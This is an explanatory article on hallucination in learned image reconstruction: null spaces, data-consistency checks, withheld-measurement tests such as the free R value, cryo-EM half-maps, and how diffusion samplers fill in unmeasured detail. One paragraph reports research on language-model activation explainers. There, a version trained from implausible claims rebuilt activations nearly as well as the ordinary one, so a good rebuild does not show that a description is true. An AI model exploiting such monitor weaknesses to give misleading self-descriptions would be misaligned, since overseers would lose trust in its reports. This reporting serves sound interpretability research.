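# Hallucination in learned outputs that cannot be checked against measurements

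## Which parts of a learned output are checked by data, and which are not?

In machine learning, a hallucination is content in a system's output that looks plausible but is false. Most people know the word from chatbots that invent facts. Computer vision researchers used it earlier, and not as a criticism, for adding sharp detail to a coarse photograph of a face. In both uses, the output goes beyond the input. This also happens whenever software reconstructs an image of an object from a limited recording, as in a hospital scanner or a telescope. The recording determines part of the image, and the software fills in the rest using patterns it learned from other objects during training. The finished image usually doesn't show which parts came from the recording and which came from training.

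### A signal with four values

Suppose the object is a signal of four numbers, (6, 4, 1, 9), and an instrument records only the average of each pair. The measurement is then (5, 5). The rule "average each pair" is the forward model, which predicts what the instrument would record for any given object. The inverse problem is to estimate the four values from (5, 5), and any answer a method gives is a reconstruction. The real signal is the ground truth, which is available in a test but hardly ever in practice.

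Two averages cannot determine four unknowns. The signals (5, 5, 5, 5) and (9, 1, 5, 5) both match the recorded averages. Adding (1, -1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, -1), or any combination of their multiples to a signal leaves the recording unchanged. These changes form the null space of the forward model. If A is the forward model and v lies in its null space, then Av = 0, so A(x + v) = Ax for every signal x. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, treats this ambiguity as the root difficulty in making sharp images from coarse ones, and points out that making a network deeper cannot remove it.

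Every signal splits into a part that the measurement fixes and a part in the null space. For the true signal the split is

(6, 4, 1, 9) = (5, 5, 5, 5) + (1, -1, -4, 4).

The first part follows from the recording by the plainest rule available, which gives each value the average of its pair. Mathematicians call this rule the pseudoinverse and write it A⁺. If noise is left aside, every reconstruction that fits a measurement y has the form

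x̂ = A⁺y + (I - A⁺A)z,

where I is the operation that changes nothing and z can be any signal at all. Apply the forward model to x̂ and the term with z vanishes, so no comparison with the recording can test it. Some diffusion models (generative networks that turn random noise into a realistic sample step by step) have this split built in. *Consecutive Posterior Fusion for Diffusive Recovery of Unobservable Image Structures* (2026) describes one that takes the second term from what it learned in training, and a variant that can push this term further in some direction while the measured part stays where it is.

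Data consistency means that the recording the forward model predicts from the reconstruction matches the actual recording to within the noise. If the actual recording is (5, 5), the reconstruction (9, 3, 5, 5) fails this test because its first pair averages 6. If the values must be whole numbers from 0 to 10, 121 of the 14,641 possible signals fit the recording. These 121 are the feasible set, meaning all the realistic objects that could have produced the measurement, and checking data consistency cannot show which one was actually measured.

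In some instruments, the null space is easy to locate. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) deals with a particle detector that has dead regions. The missing pixels are the null space, and the live pixels constrain them only through assumptions about the whole image. The null space is harder to locate in a shortened MRI scan, which skips some of the wave patterns used to build the image. Each skipped wave spans the entire image, so measured and unmeasured content overlap at every pixel.

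Noise blurs the boundary further. Suppose the instrument also recorded the difference within the first pair at one hundredth of its size, so that true values of 6 and 4 gave a reading of 0.02. If the noise on that reading is about 0.05, scaling it back up gives a difference of 2, give or take 5, which is nearly useless. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a generalised null space, which includes changes too faint to recover stably as well as strictly invisible ones. Qiu describes the distinction as a continuous scale. A feature rests mostly on evidence if it persists under another reasonable set of assumptions and changes predictably with the recording.

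### Why a learned system still returns one detailed answer

To pick one signal out of 121, a method needs a prior, which is whatever it assumes or has learned about likely objects before any measurement. Engineers used to write priors by hand, and one that favours smoothness leads to (5, 5, 5, 5). A learned prior comes from training examples. If most of those began with a steep drop and then ran flat, the likely output for the measurements (5, 5) is (9, 1, 5, 5).

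The prior and the measurement together give the posterior, which is the probability of each possible object given the recording. A system could report the whole posterior, but most return a single image, and Qiu distinguishes several ways of choosing it. If all 121 signals are equally likely, their average, (5, 5, 5, 5), minimizes the expected squared error but has no detail. A random draw from the 121 will usually have plenty of detail, but it has only a one in 121 chance of being right. Diffusion models typically aim to produce random draws, which is partly why their images look so good.

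A prior can add features to an image that clearly don't belong there. *FB-GDM* (2026) blurred 30 photographs by averaging over nine-by-nine-pixel squares, then restored them with diffusion methods whose prior came entirely from pictures of faces. One established method, diffusion posterior sampling, added facial features to a cat and face-like patterns to the roof of a cabin. The paper's proposed method used the same prior and produced no faces, so these errors depend on how a method weighs its prior as well as on the prior itself.

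Unlike a face hallucinated on a cat, extra bowel in an abdominal scan is not obviously wrong. In *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration reduced the resolution of a CT image fourfold and had an AI model restore it. The restored image contained two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features that were not in the original. These additions look wrong only when compared with the original, which a doctor with a real patient does not have.

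Astronomers face the same problem when they remove a telescope's blur. Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, show galaxy images in which a standard network produced convincing features absent from the true image. They also describe earlier work that counted a detected clump as hallucinated if its centre was more than five pixels from the centre of the corresponding clump in the true image. Astronomers studying how galaxies are put together might well want to count such clumps.

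For an auditor of AI systems, the object of study is a language model's activation, the list of numbers the network computes at one point while processing its input. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. A good rebuild does not establish that the description is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which a version that started from implausible claims ended up recovering 0.68 of the variation in the activations, against 0.70 for the ordinary version.

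### Three definitions of hallucination

Researchers broadly agree that this is a problem but disagree about what counts as a hallucination. In *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)*, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) surveyed how the term is used and found inconsistent and sometimes contradictory definitions. Three definitions from work on image reconstruction disagree even when applied to just four numbers.

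Bhadra and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean false structure that comes from the prior and that the measurements could not have produced. To map it, they subtract the null-space part of the truth from the null-space part of the reconstruction, and keep the result only where the reconstruction's null-space part is not zero. For the reconstruction (9, 1, 5, 5), that part is (4, -4, 0, 0). The truth's null-space part is (1, -1, -4, 4), so the map is (3, -3, 0, 0). The last two values of the reconstruction are each wrong by 4, but the map is zero there because the method added nothing to them. The pseudoinverse answer (5, 5, 5, 5) has no null-space part, so it counts as free of hallucination even though every value is wrong. Bhadra and colleagues intended this, because the pseudoinverse uses no prior.

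*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) defines a hallucination more simply, as a realistic-looking detail that the ground truth does not contain, whatever its cause.

In *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) call content a hallucination if it meets three conditions. The reconstruction procedure introduced or substantially amplified it, it looks meaningful rather than like random noise, and the measurement model does not justify treating it as faithful to the true object. A hallucination is Type I if a viewer can often spot it from the output alone, and Type II if it looks reasonable and only a comparison with the truth exposes it.

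If real signals always lie between 0 and 10, the output (14, -4, 5, 5) is impossible even though it fits the recording. Now suppose that on another day the instrument errs and records (7, 5), from which a method produces (8, 6, 1, 9). The steps in this output are right, but the first pair is too high.

| Recording | Output | False structure from the prior | Realistic detail absent from the truth | Meaningful content the measured case does not justify |
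|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | (5, 5, 5, 5) | no | no | no |
| (5, 5) | (9, 1, 5, 5) | yes | yes | yes, Type II |
| (5, 5) | (14, -4, 5, 5) | yes | no | yes, Type I |
| (7, 5) | (8, 6, 1, 9) | no | yes | no |

A simulation by Bhadra and colleagues corresponds to the last row. They added phase noise to the data of a simplified MRI scan, and a distinct false structure appeared in the images from all three reconstruction methods they tried. They did not count it as a hallucination because it was caused by the noise and not by the prior. That distinction is useful for tracing a fault to its source, but the structure would mislead a doctor whatever its cause, so the wording of Cohen and colleagues fits the doctor's position better.

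A workable definition for outputs that nobody can fully check combines elements of each of these definitions: a hallucination is plausible content that is false and that the measurements did not determine. Under this definition, a draw of (6, 4, 1, 9) that happens to be correct is not a hallucination, even though half of it is unchecked, as in any other draw. Wrongly removing a real detail does count as a hallucination. Xia and colleagues exclude such cases and class a vanished lesion as a general error, while other researchers in their survey include them. Including them seems right because a system that hides a lesion has usually replaced it with convincing but invented healthy tissue.

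Hallucinations differ from older kinds of image error because they look plausible. Viewers can recognise noise, and they can see that a blurred image lacks detail. Jin and colleagues say that blur and missing texture need not be hallucination. Ordinary instrument artefacts, such as streaks and ringing, have recognisable shapes and known causes. Granstedt and colleagues show their false bowel loops beside a CT image crossed by lines, which appear because the scanner took data from a limited range of angles. Both errors could harm a patient, but a radiologist recognises the lines on sight. A radiologist who suspects that a conventional smoothing filter has washed out a lesion can also switch the filter off and look again.

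### Contradicting the data, or merely exceeding it

The most useful subdivision comes from research on text. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) separated intrinsic hallucinations, in which a summary misrepresents its source document, from extrinsic ones, which add material the source does not contain. In an example from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), the source article reports that the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the FDA rejected it contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary adding that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, because the article neither supports nor refutes the claim, which may even be true.

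*Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations to imaging. An intrinsic hallucination breaks data consistency, Ax̂ ≠ Ax, where x is the truth. An extrinsic one is an error in the null space, (I - A⁺A)x̂ ≠ (I - A⁺A)x. So (9, 3, 5, 5) contains an intrinsic error and (9, 1, 5, 5) a purely extrinsic one. An extrinsic hallucination in an image is false by definition, whereas one in a text summary is only unsupported. Read strictly, the second formula also counts the flat answer (5, 5, 5, 5) as a hallucination, which Bhadra and colleagues deliberately avoided. To exclude it, the formula needs the further condition that the false content looks real.

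In *HalluGen*, the same group (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model to plant both kinds of false patch in reconstructions of 1,450 brain MRI slices. Within the patches, the intrinsic kind disagreed with the measurements by 0.039 on average (mean squared error), against 0.006 for ordinary reconstructions, so a consistency check would flag it. The extrinsic kind disagreed by only 0.003, although its error against the true image was nearly double that of ordinary reconstructions, 0.041 against 0.022. A false patch can therefore match the data more closely than an ordinary reconstruction does, which makes the extrinsic kind harder to deal with. Because the patches were planted deliberately, these results don't show how often such errors arise on their own.

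*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) argues that the two categories are too coarse for models that combine medical images with language, because the categories leave out spatial relationships, anatomical constraints and the physics of the scan.

Whether extrinsic content is a fault depends partly on what the output is for. *FixAnything* (2026), a paper on cleaning up computer-generated views of a scene, calls all content missing from the input views hallucination, and considers it useful as long as it does not contradict those views. An invented wall behind a parked van would be fine for someone who wants an attractive view of the street, but not for someone measuring the street for a court case. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) give their own formal definition, called detail transfer, but accept that the line between a valid reconstruction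 and a hallucination shifts with the application. A feature may be unfit for quantitative analysis and still help with a diagnosis.

Presentation also matters to Qiu, who largely accepts detail from the prior when the user sees it labelled as uncertain, but objects when it is passed off as recovered from the data. Even when the purpose is settled, people disagree about what counts as a hallucination. When two experts marked hallucinated patches in 50 images for the *HalluGen* study, their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, half of what the researchers considered acceptable.

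## How much does agreement with the measurements confirm?

Experts who mark hallucinations by eye often disagree, but there is less room for dispute about which content in an image can be checked against the data. An instrument is linear if its response to two objects together is the sum of its responses to each. For a linear instrument with an accurate forward model, anyone can work out which content is checkable before any method has produced an image.

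### Strong, faint and missing directions

The standard tool is the singular value decomposition, which splits the forward model into separate channels. Each channel takes one pattern in the object, multiplies its strength by a fixed number, and writes the result into one pattern in the recording. In symbols,

A = s₁v₁u₁ᵀ + s₂v₂u₂ᵀ + …,

where uₙ is a pattern in the object, vₙ is the matching pattern in the recording, and the singular value sₙ is the gain of the channel. Mathematicians also call the object patterns directions. They are at right angles to one another, so the strength of one does not affect the others.

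The instrument that averages pairs of values has two channels, each with a gain of 0.71. Their patterns are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), scaled to length one. The two null-space patterns, (1, -1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, -1), have zero gain. If the instrument also records the difference within the first pair at one hundredth of its size, (1, -1, 0, 0) has its own channel, with a gain of 0.014.

The pseudoinverse recovers a pattern's strength by dividing by the gain, which also magnifies the noise. It multiplies noise by 1.4 in the strong channels and by 71 in the faint one, so the faint reading was nearly useless.

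Bhadra and colleagues handle this by setting a tolerance ε, the largest magnification of noise they will accept. Channels with a gain above 1/ε make up the generalised measurement space, and all other directions the generalised null space. If ε is 10, the cut falls at a gain of 0.1 and the faint difference counts as unmeasured. Raising ε to 100 lowers the cut to 0.01, so the difference counts as measured, along with its magnified noise. A quieter instrument can justify the higher tolerance. With noise of 0.0005, the same faint channel would fix the difference to within 0.05. The cut therefore depends on the instrument's design, the noise and how much error the user will accept.

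Let Aₚ be the forward model with only the accepted channels. Two projections then split any signal x:

measured part = Aₚ⁺Ax

null part = (I - Aₚ⁺A)x

When only the two averages are recorded, the answer (9, 1, 5, 5) has the same measured part as the true signal, (6, 4, 1, 9), so its measured error is zero. Its null-space error is (3, -3, 4, -4), so every value is wrong by 3 or 4 even though the answer agrees perfectly with the recording.

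The measured part of a reconstruction can be checked without knowing the truth. Bhadra and colleagues define a measurement-space hallucination map, which subtracts the stable estimate Aₚ⁺y from that part. For the answer (9, 3, 5, 5), this gives (6, 6, 5, 5) minus (5, 5, 5, 5), or (1, 1, 0, 0), so the answer disagrees with the data in the first pair. A method can remove such errors by enforcing data consistency, so for a real patient, the errors this map can reveal are largely ones that a careful method would already have removed.

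### What a real scan leaves open

An MRI scanner records an image as lines of spatial-frequency data, which give the strengths of the wave patterns that add up to the image. A full scan of a 320 × 320 pixel image has 320 lines of 320 values each. A scan accelerated eightfold records 40 of those lines, or 12,800 of the 102,400 values. With a single receiver coil, each wave has its own channel, and with suitable scaling the gain is 1 for recorded waves and 0 for skipped ones. Seven eighths of the directions are therefore in the strict null space, whatever the tolerance. This fraction overstates the loss, because scanners usually record the central lines, which hold the coarse shapes and most of the contrast. The skipped lines mostly hold fine detail, but that detail can matter a great deal for a small lesion.

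Most scanners have several coils, and their combined data can be used to recover part of the missing information. Each coil mainly picks up signal from nearby tissue, so it records the image multiplied by its own sensitivity profile (*Reconstruction techniques for accelerating dynamic cardiovascular magnetic resonance imaging*). All the coils record at once, so the additional data don't lengthen the scan.

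The first pair of values, 6 and 4, shows why this helps. One coil records the plain average, 5. A second coil, closer to the first value, might weight the pair by 0.75 and 0.25 and record 5.5. Only 6 and 4 fit both readings. If the second coil's weights were 0.51 and 0.49, it would record 5.02, and the 0.02 gap between the readings would be the only evidence that the two values differ. Extra coils give the missing directions a gain above zero, but as with the faint channel, that gain can be too small to be useful.

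MRI engineers use a factor g to measure the noise added by separating the coils' signals. According to *MRI at low field*, g varies across the image because the calculation is less stable in some places than in others. Acceleration by a factor R divides the signal-to-noise ratio by g√R, so a fourfold scan with g = 1.5 has a third of the original ratio. *A 48-channel receive array coil for mesoscopic diffusion-weighted MRI* compares arrays of 48 and 64 coils on a model of a brain. Both added very little noise at twofold and threefold acceleration. At sevenfold, the 48-coil array's average g was 35% lower than the 64-coil array's, so the design of the coils matters as well as their number.

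*Tilted Microstrip Phased Arrays With Improved Electromagnetic Decoupling* shows images of a human knee reconstructed from several coils by a conventional method, without a learned prior. The images had no obvious distortion below fourfold acceleration but were obviously distorted at higher factors, up to eightfold. A learned method that returns a clean image from data at those higher factors must be getting some of its detail from the prior.

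### Mapping the errors of the prior

Bhadra and colleagues tested their maps on simulated single-coil MRI scans with threefold acceleration. They trained a U-Net, a network they used to clean up a flawed first image, on 2,500 images of adult brains. They compared it with two methods that use no training data. Total variation has a hand-written prior that favours smooth areas with few edges. Deep image prior fits an untrained network to the data from a single scan, and they gave that network the same architecture as the U-Net.

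One test set contained 69 adult brain images like those used in training. The other contained 69 images, taken with different scanners, from a dataset on children who had had brain tissue removed to treat epilepsy. This second set created a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from and those it is applied to.

For each reconstruction, the researchers computed the null-space hallucination map, which shows errors in the content that the method added in the null space. They smoothed the map, kept the strongest 5% of values, and discarded patches smaller than 100 pixels. They did the same with an ordinary error map, which is the reconstruction minus the truth.

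The two kinds of map often flagged different regions. The ordinary map combined errors from the prior with measurement noise and the phase errors that the researchers had added to the data, so the regions it flagged varied from image to image. The hallucination maps tended to flag similar regions each time. Even when reconstructions were averaged over 100 repetitions of the random noise, the averaged error still contained artefacts from the phase errors, so the ordinary map alone could not show which false structures came from the prior.

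On one of the children's scans, the U-Net produced distinct false structures that neither of the other methods produced, and the hallucination map highlighted the region. The researchers also scored the flagged regions of all the images for structural similarity to the truth, where 1 means identical. The medians were:

| Test images | U-Net | Total variation | Deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|
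| Adults, as in training | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children, unlike training | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Training gave the U-Net a clear advantage over the untrained network of the same design on familiar images, but no advantage on unfamiliar ones. The U-Net's score on the children's scans was still about as good as the others', so comparing averages would not have revealed that it had invented structures.

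The null-space map requires the null part of the true object, which is available in a simulation or from a complete scan but not from a patient's shortened scan. It can therefore show which methods and kinds of patient are risky, but it cannot rule out hallucinations in an individual patient's image. Detectors that work without the true object must rely on other clues. The decomposition can also take too much computation for a large instrument, although Bhadra and colleagues suggest faster approximations. Their simulation was meant as a demonstration, not as an accurate model of a real scanner.

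### When the forward model is wrong

So far, the forward model has been correct. Suppose instead that the instrument weights each pair of values by 0.6 and 0.4, while the software assumes equal weights. For the signal (6, 4, 1, 9), the instrument records (5.2, 4.2). The true signal fails the consistency check because its averages are 5 and 5, while the false signal (5.2, 5.2, 4.2, 4.2) passes. Enforcing data consistency more strictly makes a method follow the error in the software's weights more closely.

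The measurement-space map does not reveal an error in the model, because it compares the reconstruction with an estimate based on the same model. The phase errors in the simulated MRI scans were a mistake of this kind. They affected all three methods alike, so comparing the methods would not have revealed them either.

More data do not correct such an error. Sorzano, Jiménez-Moreno and colleagues (2022), in *On bias, variance, overfitting, gold standard and consensus in single-particle analysis*, divide the error in a reconstructed molecule into random fluctuation and bias. Random fluctuation normally shrinks as measurements accumulate, but bias from a wrong assumption remains. They study cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), in which a microscope takes very noisy pictures of many frozen copies of a molecule, and software combines them into a three-dimensional map. In their example, 100,000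 pictures supply 4 billion pixel values to determine 8.6 million unknowns. They acknowledge that this count is too simple, since it ignores correlations between pixels and gaps in the viewing angles, but they still conclude that false features in such maps come mainly from bias, above all from wrong estimates of each particle's orientation and other settings. The pictures themselves may also be wrong, because between 10% and 30% of the objects that widely used programs select as particles are something else.

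### Predicting measurements that the method has not seen

A flexible enough method can match any data it is fitted to, including the noise. A more demanding test is to withhold some measurements from the method and check whether its output predicts them. *Structural biology data archiving* considers this kind of test much more important than whether a model explains the data used to build it.

For the four-value signal, suppose the instrument also records the average of the two middle values, 2.5, but the method is given only the two pair averages. The answer (9, 1, 5, 5) has a middle average of 3, so it does not match the withheld reading. Of the 121 whole-number signals that fit the pair averages, only six also fit the middle one. One of those six is (7, 3, 2, 8), which is wrong in every value. It differs from the truth by (1, -1, 1, -1), a change that does not affect any of the three readings.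 For any instrument, a change in the null space of the complete set of measurements affects none of them, so withholding some for testing cannot detect it, whichever ones the tester chooses.

In MRI, the hidden measurements are lines or points of the spatial-frequency data. *A review and experimental evaluation of deep learning methods for MRI reconstruction* (2021) describes methods that split the recorded lines into two groups, one that the reconstruction must match and one used to score the result. In *Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Learning for MRI Reconstruction*, Yaman, Hosseini and Akçakaya (2021) train a network on a single patient's scan and split the scan's data into three sets. The network's output must match the first set, and its error on the second guides training. Training stops when the error on the third set starts to rise, because the rise means that the network has begun to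 fit noise.

If a scanner skipped lines at random, the error on the withheld lines would give a rough estimate of the average error on the skipped ones. This estimate would help compare methods, but an average cannot show whether a particular spot in the image is real. The estimate would also give no information about detail finer than the outermost recorded line can capture.

### The free R value

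Crystallographers have long used a test of this kind. X-rays passing through a protein crystal produce thousands of spots, called reflections, and researchers adjust a model of the atoms until it predicts the strengths of the spots. They measure the misfit as

R = Σ|F_observed - F_model| / ΣF_observed,

where F is the amplitude of the wave behind each reflection. The free R value is the same quantity for reflections that play no part in the fitting. Researchers typically withhold 5 to 10% of the reflections, according to *Tools for macromolecular model building and refinement into electron cryo-microscopy reconstructions*. If the free R value rises while the ordinary one falls, *Macromolecular structure determination using X-rays, neutrons and electrons* advises that the model may have the wrong kind of parameters or that the fitting strategy needs revision.

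Even good models differ from the data by more than the measurement error. *Experience with exchange and archiving of raw data* gives typical R values of 20 to 25% for proteins, against measurement errors of about 5%. Most of the gap comes from a poor description of how the atoms move. A free R value therefore has to be judged against what is usual for similar data, and that judgment can be disputed.

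Such an argument failed badly for MsbA, a transport protein in bacterial membranes. Jeffrey (2009) recounts in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* that an in-house program accidentally reversed the sign of a small difference between paired reflections. The resulting density map was a mirror image of the right one, and researchers fitted a normal protein chain into it. The same error affected a second protein, and the researchers eventually retracted five papers.

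When Jeffrey deliberately repeated the sign error on data from another protein, the usual quality statistics barely changed. One measure of internal agreement was 73.5% with the correct data and 73.6% with the reversed data. The free R value for the first MsbA structure, however, was suspiciously high at 45%, compared with an average of 33% for structures of similar resolution. The researchers blamed disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once, which lowered the free R value to 38%. The ordinary R value fell further, from 38% to 27%, so the gap between the two widened from 7 to 11 points, a sign of overfitting.

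The hidden reflections were not fully independent either. The crystal's repeating unit contained eight copies of the protein, so a randomly chosen hidden reflection could be closely related to reflections used in the fitting. This pushes the free R value down, although Jeffrey notes that the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

Jeffrey also found that a mirror image of a third protein fitted its X-ray data essentially as well as the correct structure. An object and its mirror image produce the same spot strengths, apart from small differences between paired spots, so hiding more spots would not help tell them apart. The faulty program had reversed those small differences. In a sharp map, a researcher could still notice that the protein's helices turn the wrong way, but this was very hard to see at the resolution of the first MsbA structure.

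### Two halves that share a mistake

Cryo-EM researchers cannot easily adopt the free R value, because neighbouring values in their frequency data are strongly correlated and a random selection would not be independent of the rest. Instead, they split the particle pictures into two halves and build a map from each. Fourier shell correlation then measures how well the two maps agree at each level of detail, and the point where agreement falls below a set threshold gives the resolution. The halves have to stay separate throughout because, as *Real space in cryo-EM* explains, any noise left in a map becomes part of the target for the next round of processing, after which nobody can distinguish it from signal.

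Comparing maps made from two halves of the data is a good test for random noise, which differs between the halves, but a poor one for errors that both halves share. For example, if researchers impose perfect symmetry on a molecule that is only nearly symmetric, both maps lose the small differences between its parts and still agree.

A learned prior can make half-maps agree on features that the true structure doesn't have. In *Exploiting prior knowledge about biological macromolecules in cryo-EM structure determination*, Kimanius, Zickert and colleagues (2021) trained a network to remove noise from maps, using simulated data from 543 known structures. They tested it on four other structures at four noise levels. Maps made with the network were closer to the truth than those from the standard method. But for the hardest protein, the resolution estimated from the half-maps was much better than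 the true resolution at the three highest noise levels, because the network had put the same false, protein-like features into both halves. The researchers largely fixed this by switching the network off whenever the estimated resolution was worse than 10 ångströms (1 nanometre).

*Data-driven regularization lowers the size barrier of cryo-EM structure determination* (Kimanius, Jamali and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that protects the test more directly. The team trained the network on 422 pairs of half-maps from real experiments. During processing, the software discards the network's output beyond a cut-off slightly coarser than the estimated resolution. The finest detail in the final maps, which determines the resolution estimate, therefore does not come directly from the network. For a protein from the malaria parasite, the resolution improved from 3.8 to 3.4 ångströms,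 and a comparison with a published atomic model supported the improvement.

The same researchers point out a less obvious drawback of stronger priors. Biologists trust a map partly because it shows features they know proteins have, such as helices. If the network has learned to supply those features, finding them is no longer independent evidence that the map is correct.

Another check replaces the fine detail in the raw pictures with noise and processes them again. Any agreement between the halves at that level of detail must then be false. *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* proposes this as a test for overfitting, but states that it does not reveal whether the final map retains a bias from the starting model.

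None of these tests can fill a gap in the viewing angles. Molecules often settle in the ice in a few preferred positions, and in extreme cases whole angular ranges of the frequency data are missing (*Deconvolution to restore cryo-EM maps with anisotropic resolution*). Both halves of the dataset then have the same gap. Fan, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Using spIsoNet to address the preferred-orientation problem in cryoEM reconstructions*, describe a network that reduces the resulting distortion but warn that it may help little when the views are extremely limited. For those cases, they suggest also changing the experiment, for example by tilting the sample 20 to 30 degrees so that the microscope records some of the missing directions.

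## How does a learned system fill in what was not measured?

When no measurement covers some part of an object, a method can only fill it in from its prior. Bayes' rule shows how this should work. For an object x and a recording y,

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) p(x).

Here p(x) is the prior and p(x | y) is the posterior. The likelihood p(y | x) is the probability of getting this recording if x is the true object. The sign ∝ means that the product must still be scaled so the probabilities add up to 1.

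Now split the object into its measured part m and its null-space part n. The likelihood depends only on m, because changing n leaves the recording as it was. This gives

p(m, n | y) ∝ p(y | m) p(m) × p(n | m).

The recording affects the probabilities for the unmeasured part, n, only through the measured part, m. Once m is fixed, the probabilities for n are p(n | m), the prior restricted to objects with that measured part.

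The narrowing can be useful. Suppose 10% of patients have a lesion that the scanner cannot record, but the lesion often causes swelling, which the scanner can record. If swelling occurs in 60% of patients with the lesion and 10% of those without it, the chance of having the lesion is 40% for a patient with swelling and about 5% for a patient without it. Using this association is a valid inference, but the method learned it from other patients, and the scan cannot confirm that it holds for this one.

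### An invisible lesion and three ways to draw it

Suppose there is no swelling either, so the scan carries no information about the lesion. One pixel has the value 1 in patients with the lesion and 0 in everyone else. The posterior for that pixel is the same for every patient, with a 10% chance of 1 and a 90% chance of 0. There are three common ways to turn this posterior into a single image.

The first is to show the average, 0.1, which puts a faint copy of the lesion in every image. For any fixed answer c, the expected squared error is the variance of the true value plus (c - 0.1)², so it is smallest at c = 0.1, where it equals 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

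A method that picks the most likely value always returns 0. It is exactly right for 90% of patients and misses the lesion in the other 10%, so its mean squared error is 0.10.

A sampler draws a value from the posterior, so it shows a lesion in 10% of images, regardless of which patients have one. It inserts a false lesion in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of patients and misses a real one in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. Nine out of ten lesions it shows are therefore false, and it misses nine out of ten real ones. Its error is 0.18, twice the minimum.

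| Method | Pixel value | False lesion | Missed lesion | Mean squared error | Best chance of telling its output from a real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | always 0.1 | faint ghost in everyone | no clear lesion in anyone | 0.09 | 100% |
| Likeliest value | always 0 | 0% | 10% | 0.10 | 55% |
| Posterior sample | 1 in 10% of images, otherwise 0 | 9% | 9% | 0.18 | 50% |

None of these images helps a doctor decide who has the lesion. The most likely value is wrong for fewer patients than the sampled value, but all its errors occur in patients who have the lesion.

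### Why different systems behave differently

The training target largely determines which of these answers a network gives. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (Zach, Haouchat and Unser, 2025) shows in its review of the theory that the best possible output is the posterior average if training penalises squared error. An average of realistic images is usually not realistic. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) added noise to pictures of handwritten digits and computed the posterior average exactly. The results were blurry, although every original was sharp.

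Methods that look for the single likeliest image minimise

‖Ax - y‖² / (2σ²) - log p(x),

where σ is the noise level. The first term penalises disagreement with the recording, and the second penalises objects that the prior considers unlikely. Older methods with hand-written penalties, such as total variation, fit this description if the penalty stands in for -log p(x). Some newer methods learn the penalty from examples.

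Choosing the most likely answer avoids blur but can eliminate whole categories of object. In one of Blau and Michaeli's examples, the true value is -1, 0 or 1, and the recording adds noise with a variance of 1. If -1 and 1 each have a probability of 40%, the most likely answer is never 0, even though the true value is 0 a fifth of the time.

The most likely image can look unlike most objects. Blau and Michaeli's digit collection contained 54,000 digit images and 5,400 blank ones. Because the blanks were all identical, the blank image had a prior probability of about 9%, compared with 1 in 59,400 for any particular digit image. As the noise increased, the most likely image came to be blank in most cases, although ten out of eleven originals contained a digit.

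Generative adversarial networks (GANs) add a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell outputs from real images. During training, the first network is penalized both for error against the truth and for outputs the discriminator easily detects. When Blau and Michaeli increased the weight on the second penalty, their digit restorations changed gradually from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate.

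In *Exploring the Hallucination Risk of Deep Generative Models in MR Image Recovery*, Edupuganti, Mardani and colleagues studied knee MRI scans from 19 patients, using a network that could return many different images for one shortened scan. They drew 1,000 outputs for a slice and measured how much the pixels varied. Both the variation and the error rose as they moved from twofold to fivefold acceleration and as they gave the discriminator more weight. The images varied even though the network enforced data consistency throughout. With moderate acceleration and a low discriminator weight, however, they judged major hallucinations to be quite unlikely.

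### How a diffusion model arrives at one image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, it receives images with different amounts of noise and estimates the clean image under a squared-error penalty, so each estimate is an average of the clean images that could lie behind the noise. To generate an image, the system starts from pure noise and takes many small steps towards the current estimate, usually adding a little fresh noise each time. At first, many clean images are possible and the average is blurry. As the noise falls, fewer remain possible, and the estimate settles on one detailed image. The random noise determines which image that is, and in the lesion example it would determine whether the lesion appears.

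Formally, each step follows the score, the direction in which the noisy image xₜ becomes more probable most quickly. To sample from the posterior, the system needs

posterior score = prior score + ∇ log p(y | xₜ).

The diffusion model supplies the first term. Computing the second exactly requires comparing the recording with every clean image that could have produced xₜ, with each comparison weighted by that image's probability, which would take far too long to do at every step. Diffusion posterior sampling, the method that added facial features to a cat, instead compares the recording with the average of those clean images.

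This shortcut can go wrong. Suppose an instrument recorded the pair averages (5, 5), and the candidates at some step are (2, 2, 5, 5) and (8, 8, 5, 5), which are equally likely. Neither candidate fits the recording, but their average, (5, 5, 5, 5), fits exactly, so the measurement term makes no correction.

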